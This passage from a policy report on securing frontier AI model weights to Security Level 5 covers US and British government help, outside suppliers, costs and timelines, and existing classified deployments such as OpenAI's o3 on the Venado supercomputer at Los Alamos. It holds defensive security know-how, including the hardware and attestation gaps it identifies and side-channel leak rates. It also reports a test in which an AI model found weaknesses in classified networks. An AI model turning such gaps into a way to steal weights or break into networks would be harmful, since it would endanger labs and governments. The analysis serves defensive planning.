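In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of White House AI policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton leads a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), which first met on October 15. The next day he said that companies and the government both "need to be wary" of espionage (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). His appointment could make a practical difference, because the person in charge of AI policy now also oversees the agencies that hold the classified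 warnings.

On November 5 the Justice Department announced a task force that includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the task force's duties, which include coordinating investigations, recommending enforcement priorities and acting as the contact for Clayton's group. The task force could help prosecutors if another hidden recorder is found, but it won't help labs design datacenters.

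None of these public steps gives a lab a vetting service, a joint test attack or a secure building. The White House didn't order officials to publish the roadmap or their agreements with companies, so more may exist than is public. A lab that wants to open an SL5 datacenter in 2028 should ask the NSA for specific terms now and plan to do without any help the agency won't commit to in writing.

### How Britain divides the work

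Britain has given the advisory role to parts of its intelligence services. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises companies on physical and personnel security, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the electronic intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on computer security. The two agencies have published joint guidance for datacenters. Because the advisers belong to the same organizations as the people who track foreign spies, they can base public advice on secret intelligence without revealing it.

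The British government classed datacenters as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside power and water, to give them more support in a crisis. In November 2025 it introduced a bill to put larger datacenters under security rules and make them report serious incidents. Neither step was aimed at anything like SL5, but the government is moving from advice toward obligations.

Britain has a model for test attacks that AI labs could copy. In 2014 the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme in which approved private testers attack the live systems of major financial firms. The testers imitate real attackers, using intelligence from commercial and government sources. Through a scheme like this, a government can share some of its knowledge without sending its own hackers, though it wouldn't test a lab against everything a state's secret tools can do.

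Britain also has an armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, that is better suited to protecting a datacenter than an army is. It guards civil nuclear sites, largely at the expense of the companies that run them, and the Energy Act 2023 allows it to protect other kinds of sites with the government's consent. Its officers could hold off a small team of raiders until soldiers arrive, but not a full military assault. Private guards protect nuclear power plants in the United States, so the government there would have to create such a force or assign an existing one.

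### From advice to state operation

A government can help a lab without taking over its datacenter. The most basic help is advice, which leaves every decision to the lab.

In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to a White House fact sheet. Such classified work can give a lab the sponsor it needs for clearances and an accredited room. The agreements cover only the government's networks, so they don't make the companies' own datacenters any safer.

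A government can also provide the land. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that an executive order of January 2025 made federal sites available for AI datacenters. Some of these sites have armed guards and restricted airspace because they hold nuclear material, while others are little more than empty land with a power line. A lease doesn't automatically include protection, so a lab has to negotiate for it.

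In full state operation, the government owns the facility and decides who enters. It may still hire a company to run the facility, as the Department of Energy does at Los Alamos.

| Form | Who controls the building | What the lab can gain | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The lab | Warnings and design guidance | Armed defense and accreditation |
| Contract | The lab, within the contract's terms | Clearances, accreditation and perhaps test attacks for the work it covers | Protection of the lab's other models |
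| Hosting on state land | The lab inside, the state at the outer boundary | Guards and control of the airspace, if the lease includes them | Vetting and independent inspection, unless the lab arranges them separately |
| State operation | The state or its contractor | All the state's powers in one place | The lab's need for control over its own research |

A lab that worries only about stolen weights could probably manage with advice, FBI help and a small contract to get its custodians cleared. Hosting becomes attractive if the lab also expects sabotage, because guards then need to be on site. State operation is hard to justify for ordinary research, where staff change their experiments every day, but it makes more sense for a model that the government regards as a weapon.

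### Reasons for a lab to hesitate

**State agencies have also had secrets stolen.** In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, many of whom had filled in the SF-86 clearance form. From 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. North Korean hackers used one of them in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

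These failures are a good reason not to give an agency a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse its warnings, because a lab can receive a warning without revealing its own secrets. Help with vetting falls between the two, because the lab has to send the government names and personal details, and anyone who stole them would have a list of people worth bribing. The lab can reduce this risk by asking the government to vet only a few dozen custodians instead of its whole staff.

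**The state gains power over the lab.** NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that these policies will become contract requirements. A longer version on Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, describes the targets as AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

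Earlier in 2026, the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. If the department had also been guarding Anthropic's datacenter or vetting its custodians, the company would have had far more to lose in that dispute.

A lab can partly protect itself by keeping security help separate from sales, for example by getting its warnings and vetting under an agreement that doesn't depend on whether the military buys its models. NSPM-11 leaves some room for this, since it lets agencies make exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, even with companies whose contracts they would otherwise end. But no agreement fully protects a lab from a government whose soldiers are already on site. That is a strong argument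 for using the mildest form of help that covers the threat, and for preferring a police force with its own legal duties to an army unit.

**Participation is voluntary.** A thief who can't rob a well-protected lab can try a competitor with a similar model, so helping only willing companies may just move the theft elsewhere. A lab can also spend too little on security, because much of the damage from a stolen model would fall on other people. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

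Making SL5 mandatory now would be premature, although supporters of a mandate have a point. Nobody has built an SL5 datacenter, and the draft standard still has major open questions, so a law today would force labs to follow rules that may be wrong. Voluntary pilots could show which rules work. Governments could reasonably start by requiring labs to report serious thefts and to let government testers examine the defenses of their most capable models. They could add rules for building datacenters once someone has tested those rules.

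The government can also withdraw its support. NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration, and the next president could replace NSPM-11 just as easily. That president takes office in January 2029, within the period in which the SL5 Task Force wants labs to be ready. A multi-year contract or a law would be a much safer basis for a datacenter than a presidential memorandum.

**Foreign partners may not trust one state's custody.** A British ministry or a Japanese bank that relies on a model may worry that the US government could read its questions or end its access. They have good reason to worry, since the CIA's targets in the Crypto AG affair included friendly governments.

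*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies to train frontier models in heavily secured facilities. The partnership would begin with a pilot and grow if that went well. Allies would help run the project instead of just trusting the host. But people from more countries would need access, which would give spies more ways in.

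Governments could split the decryption key for a model's weights so that no single state could load the model onto new machines. Britain and the United States did something similar with the American Thor nuclear missiles based in Britain from 1958 to 1963, which could be launched only with two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. But weights are much easier to copy than missiles, and the country that guards the datacenter could attack the chips while the model is running. Until accelerators can withstand such an attack, foreign partners would have to station their own inspectors in the server hall, and the inspectors might still miss it.

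## The work outside firms can do, and who pays for it

Many of the jobs in building an SL5 datacenter fall to neither governments nor chip makers, such as welding the shielded racks, building the device that caps outbound data, installing tamper alarms and running a trial hall. AI labs employ few people who know how to do these jobs. Outside firms can do them, but every firm that learns something about the lab gives spies another place to look for that information. A lab should therefore sort the work by how much a firm has to know about the lab to do it.

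| What the firm needs from the lab | Work it can do | What a spy in the firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing secret | Shielded racks, data diodes, root-of-trust chips, tamper sensors, trial halls with open-weight models | Deliver an altered product |
| Details of the workload | Sizing the outbound cap, checking kernels for leaks, planning power and cooling | Also pass on details that partly reveal the model's design |
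| Access to the weights, or to machines that hold them | Running a rented datacenter, repairing servers, attacking a live enclave as a test | Also copy the weights |

### How far a firm gets without secrets

A shielded rack works the same way whatever model runs inside it. The lab can tell the manufacturer the rack's dimensions, its power supply and how many decibels of shielding it needs, then check the result with an antenna. Makers of data diodes and tamper sensors need just as little information.

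A trial hall doesn't need secrets either, because testers can use a large open-weight model that anyone can download. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. Testers can encrypt such a model, put it in an enclave behind an outbound cap and pay hackers to try to steal it. They can also plant a dummy decryption key and look for traces of it outside the shield, or time two technicians replacing a GPU. They can't use an open model to learn how a lab's own training software behaves in an enclave, or how many restrictions its researchers will tolerate.

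The SL5 Task Force is planning a hall of this kind. MATS says the group will build a prototype "this year" with frontier labs, and that the work includes physically testing components, designing simple custom hardware and measuring how an air gap affects researchers' productivity. Simplify's *Security Level 5*, a job-board profile and so a weak source, calls the project MoAT and gives its size as 1 to 2 megawatts. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 2 megawatts would run at most 16 racks. That is enough to try out a weight enclave, the mantraps and the repair routine, but too small to test whether a shield can admit 100 megawatts of power and the cooling water that load requires.

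Workload details are harder to share safely. An engineer designing the outbound cap needs only one number from the lab, but an engineer checking fused kernels for leaks has to read them, and they reveal much of the model's architecture. An outside firm could develop its checking tools on kernels the lab provides from an older model, and the lab could then run those tools on the current model's kernels.

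A company that rents out the datacenter has physical access to the machines that hold the weights, even if its contract limits what it may see. Encryption helps only to the extent that the accelerators can resist tampering by the people who service them.

### What suppliers sell today

Executives of several young security companies contributed to the SL5 draft. One of them, Dominic Rizzo, founded the open-source OpenTitan project and later, in 2023, zeroRISC. The company's main product is a commercial root-of-trust chip based on OpenTitan, according to SiliconANGLE's *ZeroRISC raises $10M to expand open-source silicon security platform* (2025). The chip makers Nuvoton and Winbond worked with zeroRISC to produce it, according to Clarke's *zeroRISC, Nuvoton, Winbond produce OpenTitan secure silicon*.

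The current OpenTitan chip, Earl Grey, is in mass production, according to *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* by lowRISC, the British nonprofit that hosts the project. Its successor is still a design, and lowRISC expects to work on it through the first half of 2027. Earl Grey could check a server's firmware, but because it is a separate chip on a circuit board, it can't protect weights inside an accelerator, which needs its own root of trust. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) says engineers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra, which chip makers can choose to build into large datacenter chips.

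zeroRISC also advertises a way to transfer a device securely to a new owner, which would suit a lab that wants its own keys in the hardware instead of the supplier's. But the company describes its device management as cloud-based. An air-gapped network can't use a cloud service, so an SL5 lab would need a version that runs entirely on its own servers.

Irregular (2025), which tests frontier models under realistic attacks, announced that it had raised $80 million and already earned millions of dollars a year. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the clearest evidence that labs pay outsiders for security work, although testing a lab's models requires access to them.

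Other contributors' products are further from what SL5 needs. Tinfoil runs open-weight models inside confidential computing hardware so that its own staff can't read customers' questions. It has useful experience with attestation, but it depends on commercial chips that a state could attack physically. Lucid Computing's design for obstructing training through network limits relies on the company's own estimates. Fluidstack, a datacenter company, wants to build protection that runs from the perimeter to tamper detection in the racks, but the source for this is a job advertisement, *Senior Data Center Physical Security Engineer*, which doesn't show that the company has such a system yet.

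A firm outside this group, OPAQUE, has published a standard for sending encrypted weights to a customer's machines. The machines must attest that they meet the lab's conditions before they receive the key, and the lab can later withdraw access. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE tried the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The 91 tests in the public test suite use simulated evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so they check the code's logic but not the hardware. The system can't detect a stolen attestation key.

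Startups also compete with companies that already run large datacenters. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, announced a security package in which customers hold their own encryption keys, approve each visit by support staff and can require attestation before a machine gets a key. CoreWeave also intends to protect data during computation on NVIDIA's Rubin chips, beginning with selected machines, but does not do so yet. A lab that already rents from CoreWeave may prefer this package to a startup's product because the lab would have one fewer supplier to vet.

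### Can small suppliers matter without frontier models?

The argument that startups and nonprofits can contribute to SL5 without access to frontier models has six premises:

1. Engineers can design and test much of SL5 without a lab's secrets.
2. Labs and large suppliers won't do all of that work in time by themselves.
3. A small organization can do it without security clearances.
4. Labs will adopt the result.
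5. Buying from a small supplier won't give spies an easier way in.
6. Somebody will pay for the work until labs start buying.

Racks, diodes and trial halls support the claim about secrets well. The claim is weaker for shielding, because the government's threat lists are classified.

Labs have reason to leave some of the work undone. Nevo argues that a lab that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. A nonprofit that designs a data limiter once and gives the design to every lab removes much of that disadvantage. Large suppliers are active where they expect many customers. The agenda of the July 2026 NIST workshop, for example, included Qualcomm on confidential computing and HPE on attestation. Small organizations therefore have the best chance with items that only a few buyers want, such as the data limiter.

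A startup's lack of security clearances is less of a problem when the customer is a private lab, which can buy a rack from anyone. When a government pays for the datacenter, established defense contractors have an advantage because they already have cleared staff, accredited rooms and experience with government purchasing, while a startup first has to find a sponsor. The startup can work as a subcontractor, or publish its design and let a cleared company build it, though publishing may earn it nothing.

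Getting labs to adopt outside work is a more serious problem. A lab that installs a startup's component may need spares and updates for a decade, and many startups don't last that long. Open designs such as OpenTitan reduce this risk because another firm can take over production. A nonprofit's standard is even easier to adopt, since the lab can use only the parts it wants. The security chiefs who helped with the SL5 draft already know about it, but being named in it doesn't commit their companies to adopting it.

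The most doubtful premise is that a small supplier won't make spying easier. SiliconANGLE's figure of $10 million and the $5 million that zeroRISC announced in 2023 are tiny beside the $1 billion that the SL5 attacker can spend. Such an attacker could bribe an engineer, invest through a front company or simply buy the firm, as American and German intelligence bought Crypto AG. Suppose a lab relies on 15 small suppliers, and each has an independent 5% chance of harboring a spy. The chance that at least one does is

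1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

If the lab can fully check the products of 12 of them, only three suppliers remain dangerous, and the chance falls to about 14%.

A lab should therefore buy from small firms mainly what it can check. It can measure a rack, and it can open a diode to confirm that the receiving end has no light source. It can't easily check a service for which the supplier keeps a secret signing key or logs in remotely, since a thief who takes over the supplier gets the same access. Anyone can inspect an open-source chip design, but the lab still has to find out whether the factory followed it.

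Money is the other weak point. Perhaps half a dozen companies in the world could want an SL5 datacenter this decade, and a maker of data limiters might sell each of them a few dozen, which is too few to sustain a firm. The firm can also sell related products to banks and hospitals, or start with the lower security levels. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls against 31 kinds of attack, which gives suppliers a market they can reach much sooner. But a firm that makes its money at SL3, where software still counts as a defense, may never develop the hardware that SL5 needs.

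Donors can pay for work that has no market yet. According to Simplify, the Institute for Security and Technology's annual report for 2025 credits Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, in connection with SL5. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* describes the group's work as writing standards, building proofs of concept and advising labs, all of which a foundation can afford.

The argument holds for standards, trial halls and simple hardware that buyers can inspect, but it largely fails for services that require a lab to trust the supplier's own security. A startup selling those services needs either a rich customer or a very good explanation of who guards its keys.

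### Six months to activate, years to prepare

The SL5 standard aims to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for a lab to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The SL5 Task Force's page at the Institute for Security and Technology gives the range as three to six months. RAND allows about six months for a fast move to SL3, so the SL5 target makes sense only if the slow work is nearly finished before the lab decides.

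Suppose several tasks run side by side. If task i takes Lᵢ months and the lab has already done Dᵢ months of it, activation takes

T = max(Lᵢ − Dᵢ).

One late task delays everything. The table shows how early each would have to start to leave only six months of work.

| Task | Total time | Start before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator with new security features | About 36 months | 30 months |
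| Large shielded hall (assumed) | 24 months | 18 months |
| Tamper resistance against states | 18 to 48 months | 12 to 42 months |
| Top Secret clearances, if the lab uses them | 6 to more than 12 months | Up to 6 months or more |
| Basic controls at the level of SL3 | 6 to 12 months | Up to 6 months |

A lab that wants SL5 running on January 1, 2029 has to decide by July 2028. Chip schedules also tend to slip. OpenTitan, a small security chip, took about eight years to reach production even with Google's backing. Clarke dates its beginning to 2018, and Google announced that it was shipping in March 2026.

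In 2024 a RAND report judged SL5 out of reach for the time being. Nevo, the report's first author, later wrote that the United States would still be years away from SL5 even if national security came to depend on it tomorrow. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said that the effort was probably about three years late and had to succeed in one to two years. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, without extra effort, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

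A lab that needs protection sooner could build a site to RAND's inference-only design and keep one finished model there while it prepares the rest.

### Nevo's sprint and the IAPS proposals

Nevo wants the US government to run a national sprint of two to three years, led by the White House's National Security Council and science office. The sprint would develop the tools for SL5 but not necessarily deploy them. He argues that public money is justified because a lab bears only a fraction of the damage from a stolen or sabotaged model.

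For outside firms, the most useful part of the sprint may be its hardware program. The government would release or license some of its own technology to protect against tampering and radio leaks, and set up test sites where experts attack AI hardware. Nevo wants research funding to take new devices to at least Technology Readiness Level 5 on a nine-step scale, where a component works in a realistic environment. This would help startups get from a laboratory demonstration to a product, a stage that investors rarely want to fund. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, would also develop tools for rewriting insecure software and for proving mathematically that programs behave as intended.

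Nevo suggests reserves of critical AI components, similar to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. This is a good idea for transformers and pumps, which stay useful for decades, but a bad one for accelerators because, unlike oil, a GPU is nearly worthless for frontier AI after ten years.

The sprint ends with small pilot sites and then full-scale datacenters. The government would own the full-scale datacenters and a partnership with industry would operate them, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. The pilots would give small suppliers somewhere to prove their products. Most of the construction money would probably go to large contractors.

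IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in computer and hardware security, makes cheaper proposals. It wants an AI datacenter security standard that starts with today's best practice and later adds levels that can stop attacks by states. Governments could make the standard a condition of their purchases and export licenses, and companies could use it to reassure insurers and investors. Such rules would create buyers, and suppliers currently lack buyers more than they lack ideas.

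NIST has made a start with Guo and Tomlinson's draft of July 2026. The draft is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* points out that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts and says this one may too. The draft falls far short of SL5, so the first buyers it creates will want products that protect against more ordinary threats.

IAPS also proposes prizes, small-business research grants, and two new program managers at DARPA, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain. The prizes and grants would suit startups better than Nevo's datacenters would. For example, a five-person team too small to win a construction contract could win a prize for the first data limiter that survives a month of attacks.

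IAPS's proposal for sharing reports of attacks would also help suppliers, who can't design defenses against attacks they never hear about. IAPS notes that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of a breach in 2023 because it thought the attacker had no link to a foreign government. ARI (2026) also calls for more information sharing and infrastructure security research, and for the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure.

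Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* agree with much of this agenda. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, public-private partnerships sixth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the company could profit from several of the recommendations, as the paper discloses. RAND had independent reviewers look for this kind of bias. Even so, the ranking is better evidence of what security specialists value than of what labs will buy.

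Governments could also reward labs without paying them. In *Security*, Thiergart suggests cheaper power or exemptions from building rules for labs that reach a high security level. Access to power could be worth billions to a lab waiting for a grid connection. But the reward would tempt labs to exaggerate their security, so the government would need a trustworthy way to check it first.

### No public price for the security itself

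The only public estimate for full-scale SL5 facilities is Nevo's "tens of billions", and he gives no breakdown. Much of that would probably pay for an ordinary AI datacenter. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI datacenter capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, most of it for equipment. At that price, $20 billion buys about 350 megawatts without any special security. Nobody has published how much SL5 adds to the cost, which is the figure a lab needs.

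At the same price, equipping a trial hall of 1 to 2 megawatts with current accelerators would cost roughly $50 million to $120 million, more than zeroRISC has ever raised and possibly more than Irregular has. The SL5 Task Force could save most of this by borrowing chips or using older ones, since testing shields, doors and alarms doesn't require the latest GPUs.

### The case for building early

Building early is a kind of insurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that shielding a new 100-megawatt hall costs $50 million, while shielding it later costs $200 million and closes it for six months. If the hall and its chips cost $5.5 billion and wear out over five years, the closure wastes another $550 million. The lab then saves $750 million by having built the shield early, if it turns out to need SL5. Early shielding is worth it if the chance of needing SL5 is above

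50 / 750 ≈ 7%.

The draft standard might change, though. If the early shield has only a 50% chance of satisfying the final rules, the threshold doubles to about 13%, which is still low for a lab that expects its models to automate research. By this calculation, cheap measures that fit almost any future rule, such as spare conduits and records of the builders, are a better choice than a full shield built to an unsettled specification.

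Retrofitting may work better than this suggests. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* surveys ways to stop hidden signals in an existing datacenter, and finds that tolerating a leak of a few kilobits per second makes the job much cheaper. At that rate, a large model's weights would take decades to steal, but a decryption key could still leak quickly. Because the survey concerns monitoring under an agreement, it also assumes an opponent who gives up if the risk of being caught is high. An SL5 attacker has made no agreement and may accept being caught after the theft. Retrofits could be good enough to protect the weights if the keys never leave well-protected hardware, but they aren't a general substitute for building early.

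**SL5 would slow research.** Researchers would have to wait for signed code and couldn't work interactively in the enclave. Nevo replies that creating the option doesn't slow anyone down, because a lab can build the hall and keep working as before until it activates SL5. But activating it would still slow the lab down. A lab that is six months ahead and slows to 80% of its rival's speed loses its lead after 30 months, or after 12 months at half speed. If the Task Force measures researchers' productivity in its prototype, labs will be able to estimate the slowdown from data instead of guessing.

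Accelerators bought now for Security Level 5 will be old before anyone needs them, so labs should not stockpile special ones. Age is much less of a problem for walls, shields, pipes and trained staff. A lab can put these in place now and ask for better security in each new generation of chips it was going to buy anyway.

**The lead over open models is only months.** If anyone can soon download a model about as good as the stolen one, a thief gains little, and spending billions to guard weights looks wasteful. In *Security*, Thiergart answers that close competition makes sabotage more attractive, because once AI systems do much of the research, a lab that loses a few weeks may never catch up. She adds that states other than China would still have reasons to attack.

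Her reply is plausible, but it depends on automated research speeding up sharply, and she concedes that nobody knows how much lost time would be decisive. If the main danger is sabotage, a lab should spend first on protected power and cooling, spare equipment, and checks on training data, and spend less on limiting outgoing data.

A short lead can still matter if the stolen model is good at hacking. A thief who had such a model for six months could exploit the flaws it finds before defenders repaired them. But if open models soon reach the same ability, securing the weights only delays attackers' access to it, and the lab and its government have to use that time to fix the software. SL4 would probably be the more sensible purchase for a model with no dangerous abilities and a rival close behind.

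## Government and classified facilities that already run frontier models

Nobody has built an SL5 datacenter, but the US government already runs commercial AI models on isolated networks at guarded sites. The best-documented case is at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, which has a copy of an OpenAI model on its Venado supercomputer.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The agreement dates from January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said the company would work with Microsoft to put o1 or another of its reasoning models on Venado, and that researchers at the other two nuclear weapons labs, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

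In May OpenAI brought the weights of a newer model, o3, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases with armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. It isn't public whether the drives were encrypted or who kept the key. The SL5 draft also relies on couriers for anything too big for the outbound limit.

Venado is a government machine, and a contractor runs the laboratory for the Energy Department. OpenAI therefore gave a copy of its weights to an operator it doesn't control. OpenAI kept some influence over how the labs use the model, because it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. It isn't publicly known whether any of those researchers can log in to Venado or open the weight files.

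Scientists at the three labs use the model from their desktop computers, much like an ordinary chatbot. Vox describes the lab's computers as a closed system with no internet connection. Livermore is about 1,400 kilometers from Los Alamos, so some questions and answers must travel over a long-distance link, which the government can protect with Type 1 encryptors.

Accounts differ on when Venado joined the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), from early May, describes the move as under way. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. Vox puts the move in August and reports that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research. If Vox is right, the weights may have spent up to three months on an unclassified network, and the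 later move would not undo any theft or remove any implant from that period.

The hardware is also a weak point by SL5 standards. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, which combine a Hopper GPU with a Grace CPU. Since Grace doesn't support confidential computing, anyone who controls the host can probably read the weights while the model runs. OpenAI presumably accepted this because it trusts the lab's administrators.

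| What SL5 asks for | What is public about Venado | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Classified, with no internet connection | Whether hardware limits outbound data |
| Hardened rooms | A hall with several supercomputers on a guarded federal site | Shielding, and how fast guards respond |
| Accelerators that protect weights from the host | Chips without full confidential computing | Any protection the lab has added |
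| Vetted custodians | Some OpenAI researchers have clearances | Who can open the weight files, and whether it takes two people |
| Checked hardware | HPE built the machine with NVIDIA chips | How anyone inspected the parts |

Los Alamos has good reason to keep most of the last column secret, and some of it is probably classified. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether Venado's defenses are excellent or have serious gaps, so they cannot assign it a security level.

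### What has happened since

The head of high-performance computing at Los Alamos told Vox that demand for o3 was overwhelming from the start. It isn't clear whether the labs still use it. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* mentions only "advanced reasoning models" on Venado. If o3 hasn't been replaced, the scientists have a model well behind OpenAI's current ones, which may be acceptable for a weapons lab but wouldn't be for a company doing AI research.

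Moving Venado to the classified network cut off several open research projects, which is partly why Los Alamos is getting two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Vox expected both in the summer of 2026, but in July Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) reported only that the first server with NVIDIA's new Vera CPU was arriving for a test bed. The two systems should instead be running in 2027 and 2028, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA announces new supercomputer plans for Los Alamos* (2026).

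Los Alamos National Laboratory says Mission will come first and will do only classified work. Both machines will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, which supports confidential computing on the CPU as well as the GPU. If Los Alamos turns this feature on, it could protect a company's weights better on these machines than on Venado.

### Classified regions of commercial clouds

Most agencies don't own a supercomputer, so they rent computing power from cloud providers. A cloud region is a group of datacenters that a provider runs as a unit. A classified region serves only government customers and has no connection to the public internet. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017, and has since added a second of each. Microsoft, Google and Oracle run classified clouds too.

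In May 2024, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, where the model could read files but not learn from them. Later that year, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon made Claude available to defense and intelligence users in a classified environment.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, OpenAI runs its own safety software, keeps cleared employees involved, and deploys its models only through the cloud, not on edge devices (hardware in the field). These terms give OpenAI more control over its model than it seems to have at Los Alamos, and leave it fewer places to guard. But OpenAI plans to update the classifiers that check how the military uses the model, and each update brings new software into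 the classified network. RAND's inference-only design avoids this by keeping the software fixed.

In May the Department of War extended this kind of access through agreements with eight AI companies. A company's place on these networks isn't guaranteed, though. Amazon listed Anthropic's Claude among the models on offer when it announced a large expansion of its government regions in November 2025, and a few months later the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

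Amazon's expansion is worth up to $50 billion and would add nearly 1,300 megawatts, far more than any government supercomputer uses. These totals cover its Top Secret and Secret regions as well as GovCloud, which handles unclassified data. Amazon gave no breakdown, so the classified share is unknown. It planned to start construction in 2026 and gave no completion date.

The price is about $38 billion per gigawatt, less than the $50 billion to $60 billion that NVIDIA's chief executive quotes for an ordinary AI datacenter. Amazon's own Trainium chips may explain some of the difference, and the budget may leave out later chip purchases. A lab can't use the figure to work out how much a classified building adds to the cost.

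### What Impact Level 6 covers

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by the data they may hold. Impact Level 2 is for public information, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. Clouds for Top Secret data need separate approval under the intelligence agencies' rules.

To reach Level 6, a provider needs infrastructure reserved for classified work, connections only to classified networks, and cleared American citizens to run it. The Defense Information Systems Agency assesses the service and grants a provisional authorization, and the agency that wants to use it makes the final decision.

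With government-vetted staff and an outside assessor, a classified cloud is ahead of the SL5 draft, which relies on private vetting and self-certification.

But Level 6 is meant to protect the government's data, and it treats a company's model as just software that processes that data. The cloud provider's administrators may be able to read the weights without violating the accreditation. Level 6 also doesn't require a hardware cap on outbound data, two custodians for every operation on the weights, or accelerators that resist a hostile host. It covers data classified only up to Secret, while RAND's benchmark for SL5 is the protection that the government gives its most sensitive intelligence.

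OpenAI's promises to the military also focus on protecting the customer's data. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, which concerns a Pentagon platform for AI tools, OpenAI says that the data stays in the government environment and won't train its commercial models. This keeps the military's documents away from OpenAI's other customers but doesn't protect the model weights from theft.

Level 6 doesn't cover a model's commercial copies either. When OpenAI took o3 to Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons lab, it was also selling access to the model from commercial datacenters, so a spy could have tried to steal o3 from those datacenters instead of from the lab.

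Classified systems can have serious flaws. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) quotes the remark alongside a more cautious Associated Press account, in which an official said that Mythos had identified weaknesses during a test. Warner's version is secondhand, and how much access the testers gave the model at the start isn't public, so the reports don't show that an outside hacker could get into a classified network. But if the model found even some of these weaknesses, the networks depend heavily on keeping attackers out, and an insider or an infected drive could do a lot of damage.

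### The Energy Department's land and machines

The Energy Department is also offering its land to companies. In July 2025 it chose four sites for AI datacenters: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It had earlier set the end of 2027 as its target for starting operations. The department did not give the sites' power capacity in its July announcement because private developers still had to propose what they would build.

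The security of such a datacenter would depend largely on the lease, as it would on other federal land. The high-security facilities in NSPM-11's computing roadmap are part of a separate plan.

The department's largest planned AI machine, Solstice, is also unclassified. The department announced it in October 2025 as a system with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for open scientific research at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It would draw roughly 200 megawatts, including cooling and other overhead. El Capitan at Livermore, which the department built for classified weapons simulations, has about 44,000 AMD accelerators and draws around 30 megawatts.

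### Could they train a frontier model?

Running a finished model takes surprisingly little hardware. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits in the memory of 16 of Venado's GPUs, so the whole machine could run about 160 copies. Training takes much more. If a training run needs C operations and each of N chips performs r useful operations per second, it lasts

t = C / (N × r).

Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and got roughly 400 trillion useful operations per second from each Hopper GPU. On Venado the same run would take

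3.8 × 10²⁵ / (2,560 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 37 million seconds, or about 14 months.

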